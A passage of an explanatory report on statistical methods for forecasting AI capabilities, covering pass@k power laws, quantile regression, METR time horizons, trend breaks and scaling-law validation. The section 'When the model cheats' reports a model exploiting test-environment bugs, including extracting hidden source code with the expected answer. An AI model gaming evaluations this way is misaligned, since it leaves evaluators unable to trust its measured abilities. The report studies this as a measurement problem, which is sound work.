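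The problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^v for small x, the unsolved share is roughly proportional to 1/k^v. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so v = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this power law appears only if the success rates have this kind of distribution near zero. When they tested Pythia models on 128 maths problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with k, while the average followed a power law.

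*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for the failure rate 1 − pass@k, and its basic derivation assumes a perfect grader. If the grader instead passes 1% of wrong answers, no problem has a measured success rate below 1%, so the data no longer show which problems are hard enough to produce the power law. The measured failure rate then falls exponentially beyond about 100 attempts, and a forecast based on it will be far too optimistic.

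Most analysts fit the power law by drawing a least-squares line through −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that their noise varies with k. Some datasets don't follow a power law, and others may follow one only at values of k beyond those measured.

A made-up case shows how much this last fault can matter. Suppose the failure rate is

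1 − pass@k = 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2

The first term dominates at small k, and the failure rate falls from 100% at k = 1 to 15% at k = 10. A power law through those two points predicts 0.4% at k = 1,000. The true value is 2.6%, about seven times as high, because the second term dominates at large k.

Kazdan and colleagues fit the distribution of difficulty instead of the curve:

1. Assume that each problem's success rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters.
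2. Find the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes and attempts most likely.
3. Calculate the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, for any k.

This method uses the raw counts, so it can handle problems with no successes and different numbers of attempts per problem. It therefore allocates more attempts to the problems that look hardest, since the easy ones add little information about pass@k at high k. When tested against 10,000 real attempts per problem, its forecasts were at least as good as those of the older methods for every model and budget tested.

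The method still depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where there is the least data. A beta distribution gives every problem some chance of success, so its forecast always approaches 100%, even if faulty tests make some problems unsolvable. The method also requires independent attempts with a fixed success rate, which rules out agents that learn from earlier failures. Because a few successes on hard problems strongly influence the forecast, an analyst should read the transcripts for problems that the model passed only once or twice.

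Krajewski and colleagues combine the number of attempts with training compute C. They write the success rate of one attempt as q = exp(−A/C^α) and use the approximation

pass@k ≈ kq e^(−kq)

This formula assumes that all the problems are equally hard, and it is accurate only when kq is small. At kq = 1, it gives 37%, while the true value for equally hard problems is at least 63%. Above kq = 1, its value falls as the number of attempts grows, although pass@k cannot decrease with more attempts.

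### Fitting the top of a cloud of scores

When many people have adapted models of similar size, an analyst can fit a curve near the top of the scores instead of through the middle. Quantile regression does this with the pinball loss. For a residual r and a chosen quantile τ between 0 and 1,

ρ(r) = τr if r ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|r| if r < 0

A point above the curve pulls it up with a force of τ, and a point below pulls it down with a force of 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the forces are equal, which gives a median fit. At τ = 0.98, one point above the curve balances 49 below it, so about 2% of the points lie above the curve.

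*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses τ = 0.98 to estimate the score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Most models fall well short of that score because post-training (the further training that turns a base model into a usable product) varies widely in quality. The data cover about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and 2,400 that the team tested itself. The paper fits the usual logistic curve in log compute for each of six benchmarks. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted scores range from 42% on GPQA, a science test, to 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

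To make the fitting easier, the paper replaces the sharp corner of the pinball loss with a smooth curve:

(1/κ) log(1 + e^(κr)) − (1 − τ)r, with κ = 50

The smoothing also moves the fit upwards. For a single point, the smoothed loss is lowest when the curve passes 7.8 percentage points above it. Boundaries from this method may therefore be a few points too high where many models have similar scores, although the paper found that performance changed little on two benchmarks with values of κ up to 1,000.

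To validate the curve, the team split the leaderboard into four consecutive periods, fitted the curve on one and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The tests used only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they show that the curve was stable over a few months but provide little evidence about larger training runs.

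The coverage test also detects boundaries that are too low much better than ones that are too high, because a curve far above every model would have 100% coverage and an error of just two points. The pinball loss penalises excess height, but only lightly. On the later periods, the S-curve's loss was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute, and almost the same as that of a more flexible curve.

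The method failed on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a competition maths benchmark, where too many new models beat the old boundary. A separate fit in the paper, which includes the date, estimates that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied. Post-training for maths improved so quickly that a boundary fitted to one period was too low for the next.

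A fit at τ = 0.98 can tolerate deflated scores from almost all the models, but inflated scores from only about 2% of them. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. The paper doesn't determine the cause, but leaked questions or overfitting to the benchmarks could explain such a gap.

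The last period contains 25 models with that base, so one inflated score is 4% of the group, and the group's 98th percentile would depend mainly on that score if it were calculated alone. The S-curve is less affected because it is also fitted to models with more and less compute, but this protection disappears if many developers train on the test questions. With fewer than 50 models in total, a flat boundary at τ = 0.98 is just the highest score, so a chart of a dozen frontier models has too few points for this method.

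Deliberately fitting the maximum would be even worse, because the expected maximum rises with the number of models tested even if none improves. With a lower τ, the fit can withstand more cheating but less underperformance, so the analyst needs some estimate of how common each is.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has one-sided errors of its own. The chance that a model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t is modelled as

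P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

As before, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon at any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β). METR finds the h and β that maximise

Σ w [S log P + (1 − S) log(1 − P)]

where S is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task, usually out of eight. The weight w is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate.

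This criterion isn't robust because the penalty for a surprising failure has no upper limit. Failing a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds a penalty of 0.7, while failing one with a predicted rate of 99.9% adds 6.9. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve lowers the 80% horizon but raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer task lengths.

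In a March study of these modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The changed results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. Solving the formula for the slope gives a β of about 0.6 before the change and 0.95 after it.

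Some of the alternatives in the study work much like robust losses. One multiplies P by 0.995, so that the model always has some chance of failing, which limits the loss from failing an easy task to 5.3. Others minimise squared error or use a curve with thicker tails. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Giving all models the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

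Earlier in March, METR fixed a mistake in its software, a penalty on β² that made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Errors in the task lengths also tend to raise the newest horizons. People take different amounts of time on the same task, and the study suggests that 80% of METR's estimates for tasks without a measured time are within a factor of four of the true value. Even if the errors are as often high as low, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones METR overestimated. In its January update, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

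Nobody can remove the noise directly, so the study used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added increasing amounts of random noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve 200 times at each noise level, and measured how the horizon changed. It then extended that trend back to zero noise. This reduced the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the uncertainty is large. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

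| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | About 9 h |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few public machine-learning tasks, and a handful of tasks is enough to change the result by 40%. That could explain the drop on private tasks. The drop could also mean that the model had trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

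All of these changes lower the estimate, although METR says that the results of reasonable choices generally stay within its wide confidence intervals. This analysis therefore suggests that the standard figure for the newest model is more likely to be too high than too low. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of the modelling choices. In a January post on the method's limits, published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and code, so readers can try other assumptions.

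### When the model cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

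| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about the cheated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | An honest attempt would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Honest attempts would have gone like the rest |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | An honest attempt would have succeeded |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. A range this wide can arise without a huge amount of cheating. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 16-hour tasks: three honest successes, three cheats and two failures. The success rate P is 37.5% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if they are excluded, and 75% if they count as successes. With β = 0.6, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by (P/(1 − P))^1.67, which gives 7, 31 and 100 hours.

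Discarding the suspect attempts assumes that cheating is unrelated to how hard the task is. But a model may cheat mostly when it can't find an honest solution, in which case most of the discarded attempts would have been failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which is the most cautious of the three methods about crediting ability. The resulting estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound, because some cheating may have gone undetected and extra failures on easy tasks can raise the fitted horizon, as they did for Opus 4.6. The estimate could also be much too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. Clearer instructions might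 also help, since METR thinks prompt wording affects how often models cheat.

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That is reasonable, but a forecaster can't use the assessment as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

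## Is the newest point an outlier or a change in trend?

When progress speeds up, the first models on the new trend lie well above a curve fitted to the older ones, so a robust fit can discard the only evidence of the change.

Suppose y = x for x = 1 to 9, and y is 12, 15 and 18 at x = 10, 11 and 12. Least trimmed squares that drops three points fits the first nine perfectly and predicts 15 at x = 15. A line through the last three points has a slope of 3 and predicts 27 there. Theil-Sen also predicts 15, because 36 of the 66 pairs of points come from the first nine and have a slope of 1. Ordinary least squares predicts 19.4, which is the closest of the three methods' forecasts if the new trend lasts.

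A method that tolerates more bad points takes longer to respond to a new trend. On a chart with 12 older models, a fit that trims a quarter of the points can exclude all of the first four models on the new trend.

### Outlier, level shift or slope change

A late point can depart from an old line a + bx in several ways:

- Outlier: this point alone is off, and the next one returns to the line.
- Level shift: every point from the break onwards is higher by a constant c, and the slope stays the same.
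- Slope change: beyond the break at τ, the curve gains d(x − τ), so the gap keeps growing.

In the example, all three explain the first late value, 12 at x = 10, equally well.

| Explanation | Prediction at x = 11 | Prediction at x = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 11 | 15 |
| Level shift of 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Slope change from 1 to 3 at x = 9 | 15 | 27 |

The next value, 15, matches the slope change exactly, but real measurements are noisy. To tell a slope change from a level shift, an analyst has to estimate how fast the late points are pulling away from the old line. For m evenly spaced late points, one unit apart, with noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of that rate is

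σ√(12/(m(m² − 1)))

With σ = 1, the standard error is 1.4 for two points, 0.7 for three and 0.45 for four. A level shift predicts a rate of 0 and the slope change predicts 2. The two explanations are therefore 1.4 standard errors apart after two late points, 2.8 after three and 4.5 after four. These separations are optimistic because the calculation treats the old line and the date of the break as known.

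A breakpoint model estimates the break from the data. To decide whether a break is worth including, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and pick the model with the lowest value of

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + k log n

RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted parameters. A change of slope adds two parameters, its location and its size. With 12 points, adding a change of slope lowers the BIC only if it reduces the RSS by at least 34%.

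When only the newest point is off the trend, BIC can't distinguish an outlier from a change in trend. An outlier, a level shift and a slope change just before that point each add two parameters, a location and a size, and fit the point exactly, so they have the same BIC. When the two newest points are off the trend, treating them as separate outliers takes four parameters and a lasting change takes only two, so BIC tends to favor the change. This is only sensible if bad measurements are independent. New test software, for example, can inflate every model's score from a certain date, which looks just like a level shift. Searching for the best place to put a break also makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for one.

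### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The most systematic study of this question is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It covers four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which pools many benchmarks
- the log of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several maths benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

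For the maths index, Epoch AI modelled the chance that model i answers question j correctly as a logistic function of a_j(θ_i − b_j), where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This puts models on one scale even if they were evaluated on different tests. The WeirdML index uses a similar method, adjusted for guessing and for questions with a ceiling below 100%.

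Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure by unweighted least squares, with t in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a breakpoint, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c log t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
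| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write out long chains of thought before answering. With the split, their trend can differ in both level and slope.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window tests. It fitted each curve to at least the first four or five points, predicted all the later ones, then added one point to the fit and repeated. The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff, a period chosen in advance. In the 12-point example, fitting the first 11 points and predicting the last gives an error of 0 with a breakpoint model, 3.9 with ordinary least squares, and 6 with a fit that trims three points. This kind of test therefore shows when a robust fit has discarded a real change, but only once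 later data exist.

Epoch AI found that the reasoning split predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance (a level shift) and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others (a slope change). Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate.

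WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, conditions unlike those that recent training has focused on. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test had little power to detect a break. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis that converts the benchmark to a METR-style scale, also finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026. However, it has no measured human times to check its scale against.

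Epoch AI also checked whether its ranking of the curves depended on a few observations. It removed each observation in turn, or each consecutive 10% of the points in its daily datasets, and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. This helps guard against a single model's lucky score, which least squares alone does not do. It protects less against errors that all reasoning models share, such as those from training on material close to the test questions.

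The split has an advantage over the piecewise model because it doesn't require estimating the break from the scores. It also allows both trends to continue side by side, as they would if companies kept releasing non-reasoning models. But Epoch AI chose this division with hindsight, and nobody could have fitted the second line before there were reasoning models. More computing power when answering, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the reasoning label doesn't show what caused the acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths, where answers can be checked automatically, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

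### Records select lucky highs

Many capability charts include a model only if it beat every earlier one. This rule favours models whose scores are too high. Through noise alone, 20 models of identical ability would set 3.6 records on average, counting the first, and a chart of those records would show progress that hadn't happened.

If each model is much better than the last, almost all of them set records, so keeping only the records has little effect. Record-only data are therefore more likely to hide a slowdown than to create a false acceleration, unless the noise grows over time. The noise may have grown in METR's chart, where the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, compared with about 4 for most earlier models.

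The rule also removes evidence that a record is false. Suppose true scores rise by one point per model, and a bug adds 3 points to the third model. The measured scores are 1, 2, 6, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the records are 1, 2, 6 and 7. The rule drops the 4, 5 and 6 that followed the false record and would have exposed the bug. Falsely low scores are less of a problem because they rarely set records.

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, partly to deal with this. The first dataset included only record-setting models. The second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth connected the records with straight lines instead of steps.

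The straight lines correct for the pace of releases. If ability rises by one point a month and a model comes out every six months, the best available model is on average three points behind the underlying trend. Switching to monthly releases cuts that gap to half a point, which adds 2.5 points even if the underlying trend doesn't speed up. The study's main conclusions held in all four datasets, so neither lucky records nor more frequent releases seem to explain the acceleration.

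An evaluator's choice of models can also affect the trend, because a missing model can make a steady climb look like a pause followed by a jump. METR warns that its chart omits some of the most capable models because METR lacks the capacity to test them all. In early September 2026, its list of recent omissions included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Three doubling times from one chart

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for its 50% horizon using data from three starting dates. Brackets in the table show 95% intervals where METR reported them, and the last column shows the new estimates as growth per year.

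| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days [162, 223] | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days [129, 211] | 130.8 days [107, 161] | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth at these rates would raise that to 19, 37 or 93 hours, so the choice of starting date alone changes the forecast by a factor of nearly five.

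The doubling time shrinks as the starting date moves later, as it would if the trend were accelerating. But the three figures aren't independent evidence, because they all include the models released since 2024. The new trend lines are also based on only 11 record-setting models, plus three older ones whose values METR carried over from the previous tasks.

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, although the set of models was nearly the same. The new tasks reduced the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The software correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so it made the trend a little less steep. If the reduction grew evenly from zero to 20% over 600 days,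 a doubling time of 88.6 days would become about 93.

The uneven scale that Fithian found may explain more of the apparent acceleration, because it should make horizons grow unusually fast between 2 and 30 minutes. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. The scale is closer to even from there to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and each doubling took about 113 days. These are rough figures from three uncertain points, but they suggest that the 88.6-day trend is partly an effect of the scale and that growth in 2025 was still well above the long-run rate.

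Later analyses have barely changed the middle estimate. A dashboard by Poleg, which uses METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could still affect the slope.

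A forecast that compromises between the long-run and recent trends can still be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes one such forecast from early 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case the faster trend was real. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Growth at the long-run rate from Opus 4.5's horizon would not have reached that level until the following summer.

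### Two models above the cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same problem with cyberattack skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above either trend.

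AISI said it was too early to tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Before they were added, leaving out any one model gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the older trend didn't depend on a single result. It's also unlikely that two models from different companies would separately land above the trend by chance. But both took the same tests, which included only six tasks of eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. With so few failures, the tests can't measure how far above the trend the models are, which an analyst needs to know to tell a level shift from a change of slope.

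AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a fixed limit probably understates the acceleration. Removing the limit would make success rates too high to calculate a horizon.

Later tests are evidence against an isolated break. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow down. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, progress in 2026 exceeded the institute's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them. Repeated forecast errors in the same direction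 are much better evidence of a lasting change than one large error.

Zero Energy still doesn't give a new doubling time, because it is a different test with no estimated horizon. A jump from no successes to complete success also shows little about how much the models improved. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to the network than AISI had intended.

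### A step or a steeper slope at Anthropic

Unreleased models can add late points to a curve before the public sees them. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

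The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models help to show whether the slope changed or there was only a single step at Mythos. The newer internal models continued to pull away from the old trend, which a single step can't explain. With public models alone, someone could still claim that the slope was unchanged apart from that step. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

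That is the right kind of evidence, but the dates must be comparable. If the plot uses release dates for older models and internal test dates for unreleased ones, the newest points shift left by the usual release delay and the slope looks steeper. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check such details.

The ratio also depends on the baseline period, and METR notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a third higher than the baseline rate, an acceleration of 1.9 times would be 1.4 times. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its competitors, which would steepen one company's line without any change at the frontier. This is a good reason to prefer Epoch AI's multi-company data for industry forecasts, although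 those data end before most of the models in dispute.

Forecasters have already moved their dates earlier in response to the steeper slope. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. Such dates depend heavily on whether the newest point reflects a one-off step or a lasting change in slope. If a milestone is four years away at the old pace, a one-off gain worth one year of progress brings it to three years away, while a lasting doubling of the pace brings it to two.

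## How is a fit validated?

A curve can pass close to every measurement and still give a useless forecast. Suppose a model's loss is exactly 2 + 10^(−0.15x), where each step in x is a tenfold increase in compute. The losses at x = 0 to 4 are 3.00, 2.71, 2.50, 2.35 and 2.25. A least-squares parabola fits each of these to within 0.4%, with an R² of 0.9995. But at x = 7, with a thousand times the compute of the largest run, it predicts a loss of 2.36 when the true value is 2.09. The parabola turns upward at about x = 5, so it wrongly predicts that adding compute beyond that point makes the model worse.

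Random cross-validation wouldn't reveal much of this problem. It hides some of the points, fits the curve to the others and predicts the hidden ones. The parabola predicts any one of the middle three points to within 0.6% when that point is hidden, because there is data on both sides, but the error is 1.6% when the last point is hidden, even though that point is only a factor of ten beyond the remaining data.

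Random cross-validation is even less informative for training checkpoints. A hidden checkpoint usually has near-identical neighbours from the same run, so almost any flexible curve can predict it. It is better to hide whole runs.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

A better test is to fit the curve only to runs below some level of compute and then predict the larger ones. The gap in compute should be about as wide as in the real forecast, and it helps to repeat the test with several cutoffs. (Epoch AI's expanding-window test does the same with release dates.)

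*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* shows that the choice of test matters. When the Chinchilla formula was fitted to all the runs in one part of the original Chinchilla data, it described even the largest ones well. It was noticeably worse at predicting across a 50-fold gap in compute after being fitted only to the small runs.

The paper proposes a formula that also includes batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each update. It treats training as noisy descent on a bowl-shaped surface and adds a floor to three penalties, one each for a finite model, too few updates, and the noise from small batches. The Chinchilla formula has no term for small-batch noise. The new formula has more parameters and would probably fit better for that reason alone on the runs it was fitted to, so the paper compares the two on held-out runs. The new formula predicted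 better across gaps of up to about 1,000 times, but the largest runs used only about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the scale of frontier training.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested a different change to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With any other k, the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. They fitted both formulas with a Huber loss on log loss, using two sets of training runs, 404 from an earlier project called Farseer and 134 of their own, called SK-Grid. They then predicted runs with larger models, more data or both. The table gives the average percentage errors.

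| Runs and formula | Within the fitted range | Larger models | More data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, Chinchilla | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer, Skaling | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid, Chinchilla | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| SK-Grid, Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

On SK-Grid, the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.992 within the fitted range, yet its error on the runs furthest outside that range was more than six times as large. The robust loss didn't prevent this, because the formula has the wrong shape for these data.

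The last column is the closest to a real forecast, but it rests on only seven Farseer runs and three SK-Grid runs. In that column, the new formula's advantage on Farseer almost disappears. Its error on those seven runs also fell, from 2.31% to 1.51%, when the fit used a set of runs with a tenth of the compute. Getting a better result from much less data suggests that luck affects such a small test.

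A larger test in the same paper grouped the Farseer runs by their ratio of training tokens to parameters. Videau and colleagues held out the eight runs with the most compute at each of 14 ratios, 112 in all, and fitted each formula to the rest. The average error was 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula, 0.6% for their new formula, and 1.0% for a separate power law at each ratio. Near the usual ratio, from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the separate power laws were slightly better than the new formula (0.77% against 0.88%), while the Chinchilla formula's error was 3.5%. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the new formula did only about as well as the Chinchilla formula.

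Choosing the formula with the smallest residuals can lead to a worse forecast. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (Hog, Mallik et al., 2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. As compute grew, the performance of one group of models stayed flat, then jumped, then rose slowly. A sum of two S-curves fitted the 19 points best, with a typical residual of 0.0038, against 0.0048 for a power law combined with one S-curve. But in repeated tests on later points, the two S-curves had twice the error (0.008 against 0.004).

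Hog and colleagues used the two S-curves anyway, because the other formula predicted that this group would eventually score well above the curve for the best of all the models. That can't happen, since the group is part of that larger set. Checking whether a formula's long-range predictions are possible can reveal a problem that short tests miss.

### How small should the error be?

How accurately a fit can predict held-out models depends partly on how much identical training runs differ. Choshen and colleagues held out the models with the most parameters in each family, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the others, and averaged the error over several checkpoints of each held-out model. The best error they typically got was about 4%. They consider this close to the limit, because the loss varies by up to 3.5% between random seeds in published reports.

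They also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the large model would do no better than the best small one. Its error averaged about 18%, so the scaling laws were clearly useful. Repeating the analysis with a Huber loss gave the same trends. This is unsurprising, because some families had as few as three models, so nearly every model was a leverage point.

A 4% error is too large for many decisions about big training runs. Losses in the Chinchilla team's repeated runs varied by only about 0.1%, and most of a large model's loss is a floor that scaling can't remove. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the 240-run refit predicts a loss of 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. A 4% error in that loss is 0.08, half of the reduction that further scaling could achieve. Reports should therefore also give the error as a share of the loss above the floor, with the caveat that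 the floor is itself an estimate.

### Forecasts published in advance

When the held-out runs are old, the analyst may already know their results and choose a formula that matches them. Publishing the forecast before the large run finishes avoids this.

Marin, an Open Athena project that trains language models in public, published a forecast of the final loss for its largest Delphi run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's page for one of the Delphi models. The largest run trained a model with 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP, 300 times as much compute as the forecast required. At a loss of around 2, a 0.2% error is 0.004, which is not much more than the variation between the repeated Chinchilla runs.

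This is probably the strongest published result of its kind, but it is one forecast for a series of models built to the same recipe. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that a later 129-billion-parameter model with a different design ended within 1% of its published forecast, which is still good, but a margin five times as wide.

Marin also forecast benchmark scores for Delphi in two steps. It first predicted a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, from compute, then converted this to accuracy with an S-curve fitted to other developers' models. Each step needs its own test because errors in the two can cancel and make the method look more reliable than it is.

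In September, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced another public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well it predicts text. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the run finished on 5 November and that the team updated the data mix during training. If the forecast didn't allow for that update, comparing it with the final score tests the effect of the update as well as the curve.

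### Holding out benchmarks

A fit can accurately predict how larger models perform on one set of benchmarks but be of little use for predicting performance on others. Hog and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction. They trained 6,075 models with up to 10^16 FLOP each and fitted a power law with a floor to the best result at each level of compute, using a Huber loss with δ = 0.001. They then predicted results at up to ten times as much compute.

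| Measure | R² of the fit | Predicted at 10^17 FLOP | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on synthetic tables | 0.997 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Loss on real tables | 0.986 | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| ROC AUC on real tables (1 is perfect) | 0.991 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

All three fits have an excellent R², but the forecast for the loss on real tables was 6.5% too low. Part of this gap may come from a less thorough search for good models at the highest budget, rather than from the curve. The observed values at that budget come from only 45 runs, compared with 4,050 at the lowest, and the best of a few runs is usually worse than the best of many.

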